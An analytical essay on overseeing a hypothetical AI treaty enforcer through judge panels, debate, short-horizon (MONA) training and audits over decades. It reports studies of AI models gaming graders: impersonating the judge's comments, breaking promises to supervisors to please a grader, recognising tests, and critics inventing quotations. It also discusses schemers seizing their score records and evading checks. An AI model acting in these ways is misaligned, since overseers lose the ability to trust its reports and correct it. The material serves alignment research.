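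Planted proposals have to be rare, or the judges will become more suspicious than they are in normal work. If the panel sees sixty proposals a week and one in fifty is a harmful plant, the examiner can plant about sixty harmful proposals in a year, in addition to their honest twins. Even if the panel ranks all sixty below their twins, its true error rate could still be nearly 5%, the upper limit at 95% confidence. If one real proposal in a thousand is harmful, the panel will see about ninety over thirty years, and at that error rate it will prefer four or five of them to the honest alternative.

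### Scoring the judges

A single average would hide what kind of mistake a judge makes. The Brier score has a standard decomposition that Tetlock and colleagues also use. Sort the forecasts by the probability given, so that $n_k$ of the $N$ forecasts used the probability $f_k$. Let $\bar x_k$ be the share of those events that happened, and $\bar x$ the share over all the cases. Then

$$\text{Brier}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k(f_k-\bar x_k)^2+\bar x(1-\bar x)-\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k(\bar x_k-\bar x)^2$$

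The first sum measures calibration error. It is zero when events happen as often as the judge predicts, so that events the judge calls 30% likely happen 30% of the time. The middle term depends only on how common the event is. The last sum, which is subtracted, measures discrimination (the researchers call it resolution). It grows as the judge gets better at separating the cases that end badly from the rest.

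Suppose 20 of 100 old disputes ended with a state leaving a treaty, and three judges made these forecasts:

| Judge | Forecasts | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 20% for every dispute | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Ben | 60% for 20 disputes (12 ended badly), 10% for 80 (8 ended badly) | 0 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Carla | 90% for Ben's 20 disputes, 40% for his 80 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.21 |

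Carla has the worst Brier score, but she tells the disputes apart as well as Ben does, so she is just as useful for choosing which of two disputes needs attention. Anna is no use for this, despite her perfect calibration. Carla's error is also easy to correct because she is always 30 points too pessimistic, whereas no such correction would help Anna. *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), from Bright Line Watch, a project that monitors American democracy, publishes expert forecasts both in their original form and corrected for pessimism.

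In the nuclear forecasts, too, the experts' advantage was almost entirely in discrimination. Their discrimination score over all the periods was 0.046, against 0.023 for the others, while calibration error was tiny in both groups.

Calibration matters more when an action carries a small risk of disaster. A judge who puts the depot raid's risk of war at 1 in 50,000 instead of 1 in 500 will approve it. The Brier score barely penalizes this kind of mistake. If one judge gives an event a 10% chance, another gives it 1%, and it happens, their Brier scores are 0.81 and 0.98. Their logarithmic scores (minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened) are 2.3 and 4.6. Tetlock and colleagues recommend the logarithmic score where the aim is to avoid missing catastrophes.

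The answer sheet also needs fine divisions. The study's forecasters could answer only in tenths, and 65% of all answers were zero. A panel using that sheet couldn't record a fall in yearly risk from 1.0% to 0.8%, even if it had noticed it, because both figures round to zero.

### What a pass is worth

Passing the test would show that a panel can beat simple rules on cases like those in the archive, and that it ranks most planted harms below honest work. That would be much better evidence of its ability than its members' titles or their agreement with one another. It would not show that the panel can predict effects thirty years ahead, because nearly all of the test's answers come from shorter periods or from a simulation. The result would also go out of date, as the model of instability did after 2004.

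A more basic limit is that the planted proposals contain only tricks the examiner thought of, while training moves the enforcer toward whatever this panel scores highly. A panel could catch every missing camera and still approve a maintenance schedule that leaves all the cameras switched off on the same night. The examiner should repeat the test after training with the enforcer's own best-scoring proposals, and have specialists spend weeks on each one looking for harm the panel missed. If the specialists find nothing, the proposals may be sound, or they may contain harm that the specialists can't detect either.

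A failed test is easier to interpret than a passed one. If the panel prefers the harmful twin about half the time, its scores carry no information about that kind of harm, and changing the training horizon won't add any. The examiner should report results separately for each type of action, since a panel may be excellent at judging sensor coverage and no better than chance at judging sanctions. In that case, the states could let the enforcer place sensors based on the panel's scores and keep decisions about sanctions for themselves.

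## Giving the judges help

AI advisers might help a panel tell a good sanction from a bad one when it can't do so alone. They can study a proposal before anyone carries it out. Researchers call this scalable or amplified oversight. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes its aim as using AI to extend human judgement.

Suppose the treaty enforcer asks for a new power to send its inspectors into any chemical site in a member state on twelve hours' notice. This might deter a government from cheating, but it might also anger one enough to leave the treaty. The judges have to score the request this week.

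### Breaking up the question

Amplification gives the judge a team of AI assistants. The judge splits a hard question into easier ones, the assistants answer those, and the judge combines the answers. In Christiano's version, iterated amplification, designers then train a new system to answer as the assisted judge would, and copies of that system become the next team of assistants. (This runs into Byrnes's worry that a learned stand-in may diverge from the person it imitates.)

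For the inspection power, the judge might ask how likely it is to deter a breach over the next thirty years, and how likely it is to drive out a member. The judge would also ask how much each event would change the risk that the ban collapses in that time. Say the assistants put the chance of deterring a breach at 30%, and estimate that this would lower the risk of collapse by 10 percentage points. They put the chance of driving out a member at 5%, which would raise the risk by 60 points. The expected gain and loss are then

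$$0.30\times 10 = 3 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.05\times 60 = 3$$

They cancel exactly, so the panel has no reason to prefer the new power to leaving things as they are. A small change in one estimate settles the matter either way:

| Chance of driving out a member | Expected gain | Expected loss | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3 points | 1.8 points | 1.2 points safer |
| 5% | 3 points | 3 points | None |
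| 7% | 3 points | 4.2 points | 1.2 points more dangerous |

The judges now know to spend their afternoon on the chance of losing a member. If it is 7% instead of 5%, the chance of deterrence would have to be 42% instead of 30% to make up for it. A judge who scored the request by general impression might have spent the time on deterrence, which matters much less.

The judges still have to make the crucial estimate, and an assistant could help by looking for precedents. If it found forty cases in which a treaty body gained a similar power, and a member left in two of them, its best estimate of the chance of a member leaving would be 5%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.6% to 17%. Narrowing the interval to between 3% and 7% would take about 450 cases.

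The judge could split the estimate again, into a 50% chance that some government objects strongly, a 40% chance that it then threatens to leave, and a 25% chance that it carries out the threat. These multiply to 5%. If the true figures are all a fifth higher, the answer is 8.6%, and if all are a fifth lower, it is 2.6%. Splitting a question helps only if somebody can answer the parts better than the whole. The panel's diplomats can find out whether a government objects today, but not whether it would carry out a threat in year eighteen.

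A list of sub-questions can also leave out the one that matters. In a test by Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), reported in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, GPT-5-mini split each question into about nine parts, people answered the parts it was unsure of, and the model combined the answers. On the questions where the AI was least confident, this raised accuracy by 25 percentage points for questions about long texts and by 10 for looking up facts. It lowered accuracy by about 42 points for graduate-level science.

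The help made no difference to detecting deception. The assisting AI broke down the subject of each conversation, such as gardening advice, and never asked whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously. These figures come from fewer than 200 questions and from people without special expertise, so their exact size means little, but it is easy to imagine the same failure on a treaty panel. An assistant might split a request for snap inspections into cost, staffing and legal wording, and nobody would ask whether the enforcer is gathering power. A designer could guard against this by adding that question to every file.

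### Two AIs argue before the panel

In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two equally capable AIs argue opposite sides and a judge picks the winner. One would tell the panel that governments have protested against such powers before without leaving, while the other would name the two members most likely to leave. Neither can safely hide an awkward fact, because its opponent gains by bringing it up. The proposal assumes that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

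Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran the strongest test with people, in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Their experiments involved 507 people and covered little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life and supersonic aircraft. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, argued for a true statement and another for a false one, in three short turns each. Judges picked the true statement 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% afterwards.

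That is a real gain, but random guessing would have scored 50%. The judges started below that partly because the researchers had arranged for about half of them to begin with a false belief about the topic. Pooling the judges' votes, weighted by confidence, did better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting judges discuss the debate afterwards added nothing, which suggests that members of a treaty panel should vote separately.

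When AI models were the judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance.

These judges only gave verdicts, whereas the treaty's judges would also be training the enforcer. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied this kind of training in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). They trained a Gemini model on competition-style mathematics problems, rewarding it when a weaker, unchanging model accepted its solution. The reward rose while the share of correct answers fell. The model had learned tricks such as inserting comments that posed as the judge's own, and before training was a third complete, about 90% of its solutions impersonated the judge in some way.

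The researchers then added a critic, which was rewarded for persuading the judge that the solution was wrong. The judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic, and then held steady. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%. Since a solution is a single action, one that fools the judge is a single-step hack, which MONA does not address. A treaty designer could use MONA's short horizon against plans that take several weeks and a critic against the slanted dossier.

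But the critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials it won almost every time by writing at length, until the researchers limited its words. They tested limits of up to 150 words and think that, without some such restriction, the critic would probably hack the judge by default. When they weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations. A limit of 150 words may leave enough room to point out an algebra mistake, but it leaves little room to explain why a government might leave a treaty in twenty years.

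All of these experiments had an answer key, because the researchers needed one to measure a gain. None of the researchers asked judges about long-range consequences that nobody knew. Kenton and colleagues say the most critical open question is whether the benefits carry over to tasks without a checkable answer.

### When advice makes people surer

The easiest way to help the judges would be to have the enforcer attach an explanation to its request, covering which sites it is concerned about, why it needs to arrive within twelve hours, and why it expects every member to stay. The judges might learn something they would otherwise miss, though the explanation could be as slanted as the enforcer's dossier.

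Debate researchers have tested something similar as a baseline: a single AI that argues for an assigned answer. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, the judges' accuracy stayed about the same, at 51.3% before and 48.8% after. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that a debate about COVID-19 claims raised people's accuracy by 6.9 points, while a single adviser lowered it by 1.3. These advisers had to defend false answers as well as true ones, so an honest enforcer would probably help more.

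Even when the AI picks its own answer, its explanations seem to raise people's confidence more than their accuracy. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered 37.0% of questions correctly alone and 49.8% once they saw the AI's answer. Adding explanations made them more confident but no more accurate. In *The explanation makes sense* (2026), people who classified news articles also became more confident with AI help, whether or not the AI's label was right. The study suggests they may have been responding largely to how persuasive the explanation was.

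Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, looked at what happens when the advice is wrong. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered questions about small visual details in films, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their AI nearly always got wrong. In the experiment that also measured confidence, the results without money at stake were as follows:

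| | No AI available | AI available |
|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer | 17% | 1% |
| Answered correctly | 28% | 10% |
| Average confidence | 29.6 | 75.9 |

When people earned ten cents for a right answer and lost ten for a wrong one, they asked the AI less often and got 17% right with it, but still declined to answer only 2% of the time. The study shows that an available answer can stop people from admitting that they don't know. For a treaty panel, "I don't know" will often be the correct response to a question about year thirty. The study doesn't show that AI advice usually harms people, since the researchers picked questions on which it would.

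Giving judges time to do their own research may not solve this. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat et al., 2025) found that people became more confident in an AI's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong. In another of its experiments, people who consulted an AI on law, medicine and an artificial language were right 71% of the time, while the AI alone was right 75% of the time. Reading the AI's arguments for both possible answers helped people when the AI was wrong, but did not help overall. The models were old, and a stronger one would probably be wrong less often but more convincing when it was wrong.

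How much people rely on an adviser also depends on what it shows them. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people checked facts with an AI assistant. They relied on it too much when they saw its verdict, explanation and confidence, but trusted it more appropriately when they saw only the search results and evidence. The treaty's judges could therefore receive the forty precedents without the enforcer's conclusion, preferably from a search that the enforcer didn't run.

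The judges could also have a box marked "can't tell". If most of them tick it, the designer could give the proposal the same score as leaving things alone, so that training wouldn't favour proposals the judges can't assess.

### Is it enough to compare arguments?

A defender of debate could reply that the judges only have to decide which side argued better, as a jury does, and can leave the forecasting to the debaters. Carro and colleagues' results give this some support, since their judges weren't experts and still improved.

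*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers a closer test. One AI solved a programming problem or logic puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker AI judged it. In three of the five pairings of stronger and weaker models, the judge scored 7 to 16 points higher with the critic than when it heard only from the solver. In the other two, the critic made no difference.

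Where debate helped, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims as well as comparing arguments, for instance against a specific input on which the program would fail. In the pairings without a gain, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the objection as testimony rather than check it. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule.

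In the treaty case, the debater who favours the new power might object that one of the two withdrawals among the forty precedents happened before the treaty body gained its power. The judges can look up the date, and if the objection is right, the estimate falls from 5% to 2.5% and the power looks worth having. The opponent might answer that governments will be touchier about sovereignty in twenty years than they were in those cases. The judges have no way to check this prediction, so they have to judge how plausible it sounds. Debate can correct the facts that go into a forecast, but the judges must still decide how far the past is a guide to year thirty.

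Even judges who check a long argument can miss an error in it. Suppose the case for the power rests on a hundred estimates, each with an independent 99% chance of being right. The chance that all of them are right is only about 37%. The opponent can say that at least one estimate is probably wrong but may be unable to find which, and each one looks sound to the judges.

Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes a version in which both debaters know that the argument has a flaw, but finding it would take more computation than either can manage. It proposes that the second debater assign a probability to each part of the argument, so that it doesn't have to find the false one. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) is optimistic about this approach. The approach may handle arguments too long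 to search, but somebody still has to estimate the probability of a claim about year thirty.

### Who checks the adviser

The judges can track how accurate an adviser's short-range predictions are, and AI forecasters already do about as well as very good human ones on questions that resolve within months. To use the adviser for the inspection power, the judges have to assume that an adviser who predicts accurately a few months ahead will also do so over the next thirty years.

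Suppose two advisers agree that the new power creates a 0.2% risk of losing a member in its first year. One thinks the risk will stay the same every year. The other thinks governments will get used to the inspections, so the risk will fall by a tenth each year.

| | Risk stays the same | Risk fades |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of losing a member within 5 years | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| Chance of losing a member within 30 years | 5.8% | 1.9% |
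| Net effect on the risk of collapse | 0.5 points more dangerous | 1.9 points safer |

The panel should reject the request if it believes the first adviser and approve it if it believes the second. The two advisers' short-range records will be practically identical. Someone would need to compare more than 40,000 cases of each kind to tell from five years of withdrawals which adviser is right.

Adding a third adviser to check the other two doesn't settle the matter, since the third has no record on thirty-year questions either. Letting a group of advisers confer doesn't settle it if they are all alike. Carro and colleagues also had panels of seven AI judges discuss debates. When the seven were copies of one model, judges who were right but outnumbered gave up their answer 16.5% of the time, and judges who were wrong and outnumbered corrected theirs only 8.6% of the time. With a mixture of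 models, the right judges gave up their answer 11.1% of the time and the wrong ones corrected theirs 27.8% of the time. A treaty panel should therefore draw its advisers from different developers, though they may all have been trained on much the same books about international politics.

The same difficulty arises if the advisers have to be as capable as the enforcer. One proposal is to build up trust in stages, with people checking a modest AI, that AI checking a somewhat stronger one, and so on. If $p_j$ is the chance that the check at stage $j$ works, the whole chain of $n$ stages works with probability

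$$p_1\times p_2\times\dots\times p_n$$

If five stages each work 90% of the time, all five work together 59% of the time. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimated the best achievable success rates for oversight from games between AI overseers and AIs trying to get past them. At a gap of 400 Elo points, which in chess would let the stronger player win about ten games in eleven, oversight succeeded 51.7% of the time in debate and 10.0% when the overseer had to spot a backdoor hidden in a program. The rates fell further as the overseen system became stronger. Every game had a winner, so the researchers could tell when a check had failed.

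The panel can base its extrapolation on somewhat more evidence by asking each adviser to predict what will happen along the way. If governments are getting used to snap inspections, they should complain about them less. Suppose they file 40 formal complaints in the first year. The adviser who thinks the resentment will fade might predict about 26 in the fifth year, and the other might still predict 40. Complaints are common enough for the panel to see a difference like that within a few years. It would then have some reason to prefer one adviser, provided that governments which stop complaining are also less likely to leave. That may not always hold, because a government that has quietly decided to leave might stop complaining too.

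## Keeping the system and its judges reliable for decades

Even if the panel and its advisers score every proposal well in the treaty's first year, the enforcer must still behave in year twenty as it did in training. By then most of the founding judges will have retired, and their replacements will have to score the enforcer just as carefully.

### What a short horizon doesn't settle

Ngo and Shah disagreed about much of the case for short-sighted training, but agreed that it need not produce a short-sighted system. Training on this week's score changes which actions the system takes, but its goals and how far ahead it plans may be quite different from what the designer intended. Farquhar and colleagues concede this about MONA.

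In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith distinguishes the period over which training pushes a system to earn reward from the period the system may come to care about. The treaty enforcer's training period is one week, but it might still come to want to be in charge of the ban thirty years from now. Training will weaken that wish only if the wish lowers the enforcer's score that week, and it may not. An enforcer that wants to stay in charge has a good reason to score well, since states are more likely to keep an enforcer that pleases its panel.

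MONA also needs a system that can think far ahead. Judges who look decades ahead will favour proposals that deal sensibly with those decades, so the enforcer has to learn how governments might react to a sanction in year ten. It could write the same proposal whether it cares about what happens in year ten or only about the judges' approval.

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes several kinds of motive that can all earn top scores in training. A system might want the score itself, or something close to it, such as staying in use. It might be a schemer, which earns scores as a means to something it wants in the distant future. Or it might have a patchwork of narrower motives and habits that together cover the cases in training, such as checking every gate on a site plan. An enforcer with any of these motives would propose full sensor coverage to a panel that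 can spot a gap. The difference might appear only if the panel lost the power to switch the enforcer off. A schemer would then have little reason to keep behaving well, while a system with a patchwork of motives would probably keep checking gates.

It is hard to say which kind is most likely. One argument for schemers is that very many distant goals would lead a system to scheme. But a schemer also needs to reason about when to stop earning scores, and that reasoning may weaken because it is never needed in training. A patchwork is more plausible if training uses only a few kinds of reward. These arguments are theoretical, and *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, by the same author, adds that the model leaves out how reflection and deliberation change an AI's motives. This is a large omission here because the system will spend decades thinking about one treaty.

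MONA may at least improve the odds of getting a safe system. *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that MONA favours, but doesn't guarantee, systems that care only about the present action over systems that care about a longer stretch of reward. A system that cares only about the present action should be safer, because it is nearly impossible to take over the world in one action. But the essay argues that this is only limited reassurance. If the enforcer ever gained control of its score records, it could easily give top marks to all the earlier actions that had helped it do so. Even a slight tendency to honour such a bargain between its earlier and later actions might lead it to spend many weeks working toward that control.

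Carlsmith's warning about long episodes applies to a system that cares about a longer period. The treaty enforcer's deployment has no end date, and if the system regards all of it as one period, taking over may be a workable way to score well.

Redwood Research also suggests that a developer could train a system with MONA and then set the approval to zero when using it, so that every action again earns the reward for the whole task. The system would then pursue the final result as hard as an ordinary RL system would. This would be a bad idea for the treaty enforcer, because the only result anyone can measure soon enough is the compliance record.

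### Siding with the grader

When a grader rewards what the developers intend, a system that does what the developers intend looks just like one that does what the grader rewards. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell them apart. They trained two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented articles, memos and textbook pages. They taught one copy that the automated grader rewards finishing a task by any means while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and taught the other the reverse.

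Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, in a task that it couldn't finish without the tool. The researchers ran this test on versions of OpenAI's o3 from early and late in a training run that included no safety training. The models broke their promise at these rates:

| Stage of training | Told that the grader rewards finishing | Told that the grader rewards honesty |
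|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Later versions also sided with the grader more often on coding style, such as which quotation marks to use. Their preferences among the other authorities, such as users and the company's leadership, changed much less. To check the method, the researchers trained three models, one to please the user, one the grader and one the leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model was trained to please.

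RL does not always have this effect. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the study on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RL, and did not find the effect.

A treaty enforcer that sides with its grader may not be following its judges in the way an approval-directed agent should. Christiano's Arthur acts on what Hugh would say after long consideration, whereas the late version of o3 acted on what it believed the scoring process rewards. These differ whenever judges are hurried or mistaken. The designer could adapt the experiment to test which one the enforcer follows. One copy's documents would say that the panel's score sheet rewards a record with few reported breaches, while the same judges say in long interviews that they want to hear about every breach. The other copy's documents would swap the two preferences. An enforcer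 that follows the score sheet in both cases has learned to act on the scoring process rather than on the judges' considered views.

The late version of o3 was also honest 91% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. If the enforcer's honesty depends on such a belief, it could report breaches faithfully for twelve years and then stop when it reads that the incoming panel prefers calm. A designer who saw only the 91% result could miss this risk.

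### Traits that spread along with good scores

Training can also spread habits that no judge meant to reward. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with an equation from evolutionary biology. Let $s$ measure how much of a trait an output shows, and let $\omega$ be the factor by which a training step changes that output's probability. For any trait that people can read off the output, the average level $T$ then changes by

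$$\Delta T=\operatorname{Cov}(\omega,s)$$

The covariance is positive when outputs with the trait tend to gain probability, whatever the reason.

Suppose 20% of the enforcer's proposals rely on tips from one member state's intelligence service. The tips are usually good, so the panel tends to like these proposals. A round of training makes each tip-based proposal 8% more likely and each other proposal 2% less likely. The covariance is $0.2\times1.08-0.2=0.016$, so the tip-based share rises from 20% to 21.6%. If the ratio between the two factors stays the same, the share reaches 82% after thirty rounds. The member state can then mislead the enforcer by planting a false tip about a rival's factory.

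Soubki and colleagues tested a situation much like this on a very small language model. The model answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with a hint from the user, and it was rewarded only for correct answers, not for following hints. When the training hints were right at least half the time, the model followed almost every wrong hint in a later test. In a simpler simulation, the researchers also found that a trait can't spread if no output shows it at the start, so a designer does best to look for unwanted habits while they are still rare.

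Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, proposes a related framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar hypothesis from a toy model, in which reasoning about reward comes to dominate once the training is varied enough, even if it is very rare at the start.

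This is a problem for the treaty's designer, who wants varied training because nobody knows what the enforcer will face in thirty years. The enforcer should practise on sensors, sanctions, amnesties and negotiations. These tasks have little in common except the panel that scores them, so learning what the panel likes is the one skill that helps with all of them. Because MONA scores one step at a time, it encourages the enforcer to please the panel at each step. That is less dangerous than a long plan to seize the score records, but it is how a slanted dossier gets produced.

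### Checks on the system

In a companion post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark and colleagues recommend auditing versions of a system during training as well as after release. A system that seeks reward may behave perfectly while a grader is watching, so training it against misbehaviour may only teach it more about what the grader rewards. The treaty's designer could save a version every few weeks, run the score-sheet experiment on each, and stop training if the enforcer follows the sheet increasingly closely.

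Another check is what Redwood Research calls an honest test. The designer puts the system in an isolated computer and truthfully offers it full control over its own training and scores. A system that cares only about its present reward should take the offer, even if it knows the designer will then not use it. A sound system will decline, but so will one that mainly wants to stay in use. A system may also decline because it doesn't believe the offer, and it will have more reason to doubt it if the designer has trained earlier versions against the same test.

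The designer could test more directly whether the enforcer cares about later steps by having it choose between a routine inspection that it knows will score 0.70 and a request for permanent access to a port that it knows will score 0.65. If it cares only about the present step, it should choose the inspection. If it keeps requesting access, it may value something that comes later. But a schemer that recognises the test will also choose the inspection, and Højmark and colleagues saw models recognise such set-ups as tests and answer accordingly.

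Keeping some good judgments out of training also helps. Suppose specialists spend three weeks reviewing one proposal in fifty, and their verdicts never affect the enforcer's scores. If the panel's scores rise over the years but the specialists' verdicts don't get more favorable, the enforcer is probably getting better at pleasing the panel.

These checks lose their value if the designer retrains the enforcer until it passes. Suppose a check catches 90% of bad systems and never fails a good one. If 30% of training runs produce a bad system, about 4% of the systems that pass will be bad. If 99% of runs produce a bad system, 91% of the systems that pass will be bad, and the designer will mostly have selected for systems that can hide their flaws. Redwood Research thinks competition could push AI companies to keep retraining this way, because the alternatives are to use a visibly flawed system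 or to fall behind. A group of states with a treaty to enforce might be under less pressure. It could stop after the third failed run and keep its human inspectors for another five years.

### Freezing the enforcer

Once the enforcer has passed its checks, the states could freeze it so that no further training changes it. The panel could still veto its proposals, but the panel's scores would no longer be used to train it. The test results would continue to describe the system in use, and no later government could alter the enforcer by packing the panel.

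A frozen system can't learn from its mistakes, however. If someone finds a way to make the weapon with brewing equipment, the enforcer can read about the discovery, but it won't get any scores that train it to choose which breweries to visit. Governments will also have decades to study the same system, and a trick that fools it once will probably keep working.

Freezing the enforcer may not even keep its behaviour the same. Højmark and colleagues point out that a system that pursues its grader's approval has nothing to anchor its behaviour when no grader is present. Redwood Research describes a related problem with systems that want to remain in use. Once such a system has passed inspection and training has ended, it has little more to gain soon, so even a slight interest in long-term influence may begin to guide what it does. Its values may also shift as it thinks about them, and the change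 can spread between running copies through shared notes, which the enforcer will have thirty years of.

Under continued scoring, training would last as long as the treaty. The panel could teach the enforcer about breweries within months, and the enforcer would always have a judge to answer to. But its conduct would depend on every panel that ever scored it, perhaps including the order in which they served. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, write that researchers lack a principled understanding of how an agent's training history affects its behaviour in new environments. They studied more than 100 sequences of training tasks to help fill this gap, but nobody has studied a sequence of ten treaty panels.

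The states might combine the two by freezing the enforcer for five years at a time. At the end of each period, designers would train a new version from the original system, using all the cases scored so far, and test it alongside the old one. Replacing the old version would remove habits it had developed through its own notes, but habits encouraged by the panels' scores would return because the new version would learn from the same scores. A government that found a weakness just after a new version came into use would have nearly five years to exploit it.

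### Panels that replace panels

Christiano thinks an approval-directed agent's stability depends on its judge's. The agent's conduct should hold steady for thirty years if the judge's standards do, and will change if they change. Whether the treaty lasts therefore depends on how each panel passes its standards on to the next.

Suppose the founding judges would score a full sensor network 0.10 higher than a cheaper one with blind spots. Each panel serves three years and learns this margin from the panel before it, with a typical error of 0.03. If the errors are independent, then after nine handovers the typical error is

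$$0.03\times\sqrt{9}=0.09$$

The tenth panel then has a 13% chance of preferring the network with blind spots, even though no panel made a large mistake. If every panel learned the margin from the founders' own files instead, the error would stay at 0.03, and the chance would be less than 0.05%.

The states could also test each new panel by having it score 200 pairs of proposals that the founding panel had scored, without seeing the founders' scores. If each score has a random error of 0.1, a change of 0.05 in the average margin would stand out clearly. The states could then decide whether the new panel had drifted or had learned something. The test would become less useful over time, because a judge in year thirty may know little about a type of sensor last made in year eight.

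A government that wants to cheat could try to capture the panel by placing loyal judges on it or bribing those already there. If each of nine judges has an independent 20% chance of being under such influence, the chance that a majority is captured is 2%. Over ten successive panels, the chance of this happening at least once is 18%. Governments act on purpose, so the judges' chances won't really be independent, and the true risk could be higher. If the states replace only three judges a year, a coalition that wins control of appointments needs two rounds to get a majority, which gives the others some time to object. Continued scoring makes capture more harmful, because a captured panel can teach the enforcer habits that outlast the panel's term.

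Honest judges can also favour their own time in office. A commenter on Farquhar and colleagues' blog post likened MONA to a series of generations that each serve their own interests, and the comparison fits the panels at least as well as the system. Suppose that delaying the replacement of old sensors saves 3 units this year but loses 1 unit in every later year. A panel that will serve for two years after this one would see a net gain of 1 unit, but over thirty years the delay would lead to a net loss of 27. Each panel could therefore find a reason to leave the sensors to the next.

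Paying judges a bonus years after they leave, if the ban has held up well, would give them a reason to approve of sensors with blind spots. The bonus would have to depend on something people can measure, which again means the compliance record, and blind spots keep that record clean. The judges would then have the same incentive that MONA removes from the machine they score.

### A design for millions of years

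In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman explain how they think an institution could keep to its founders' intentions for millions of years. They claim this would be feasible with enough investment, but say little about whether anyone would want to do it.

The institution first has to preserve a record of what its founders wanted. Written rules leave gaps, so it would store whole minds that can judge new cases. These might be computer emulations of the founders' brains, or AI systems whose judgments are mostly unambiguous. Digital error correction would keep each copy exact. With copies in many places, only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate act could destroy them all.

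AI systems would then do all the work the institution needs to survive, and the institution's values could start to change through that work. If an AI's values are spread across many habits and intuitions, as a person's seem to be, learning new facts may shift them. For important or unfamiliar decisions, the institution could therefore start up a fresh copy of the original mind, tell it only what it needs to know, and ask for its verdict. To limit the influence of any one briefing, it could brief several copies in different ways and let some of them advise on how to brief the others. It could frequently reset systems with routine tasks to a well-tested state. Systems with less background knowledge could supervise and retest those that need a long memory for their work. The supervisors might not understand every action, but they could still block a catastrophic one.

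If drift is random, a majority vote among many slightly different systems would remove most of it. Systematic problems might become noticeable when well-informed copies endorse something that less-informed copies strongly reject. If nobody could resolve the disagreement, a cautious institution could keep its systems away from whatever caused it. In the extreme, that would mean halting philosophy, or even technological progress.

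Finally, the institution has to survive its enemies. Forethought considers an institution with uncontested military and economic dominance. It could build loyal AI systems that far outnumber everyone else, and watch other people closely enough to stop them from making weapons of mass destruction or founding a rival institution.

### What a panel could borrow

The stored judge is probably the most useful part for a treaty panel. An AI model of the founding panel, freshly loaded from storage, could give every important proposal a second score. If it gave a plan 0.3 and the living panel gave it 0.8, the states would know to investigate. Its score wouldn't need to affect training. It would work like the test on old pairs, but it could also judge sensors the founders never saw.

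But somebody has to tell the stored judge about those sensors, and the enforcer will have written much of the file. Briefings from several separate sources would help. The copies should also vote before they talk to each other, because Carro and colleagues found that copies of one model can persuade each other to abandon correct answers.

Frequent resets would suit some of the enforcer's work. It can place sensors from a site plan without remembering past work, so the states could restore that part of it to its tested version every week. But it would negotiate badly if it forgot what a minister had promised months earlier. For negotiations, the states could let it keep its notes and have a second system that can't see them check each proposal for serious harm.

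However, these measures only preserve what the founders wanted, and a treaty panel also has to predict what will work. In year forty, a perfect copy of a founding judge would still favor keeping the ban. But it would be no better than before at predicting whether an embargo will help, and its picture of how governments behave would be forty years old. A briefing can supply new facts, but the copy still has to forecast from them.

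A perfect copy would also preserve the founders' mistakes. If they trusted quiet records too much, every fresh copy will repeat that mistake, and the stored judge will object whenever a living panel learns better. Forethought warns that a stable institution could pose an existential risk if its values were poorly chosen and too inflexible. But it also allows for an institution whose values only certain people can change. An approval scheme could be like this, since whoever appoints the judges could change what the enforcer does.

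The two designs are also in some tension. *AGI and Lock-in* assumes that developers will have learned to give AI systems the goals they intend. A designer who could do that reliably would have much less need for short-sighted training, which is meant for systems whose goals nobody can be sure of.

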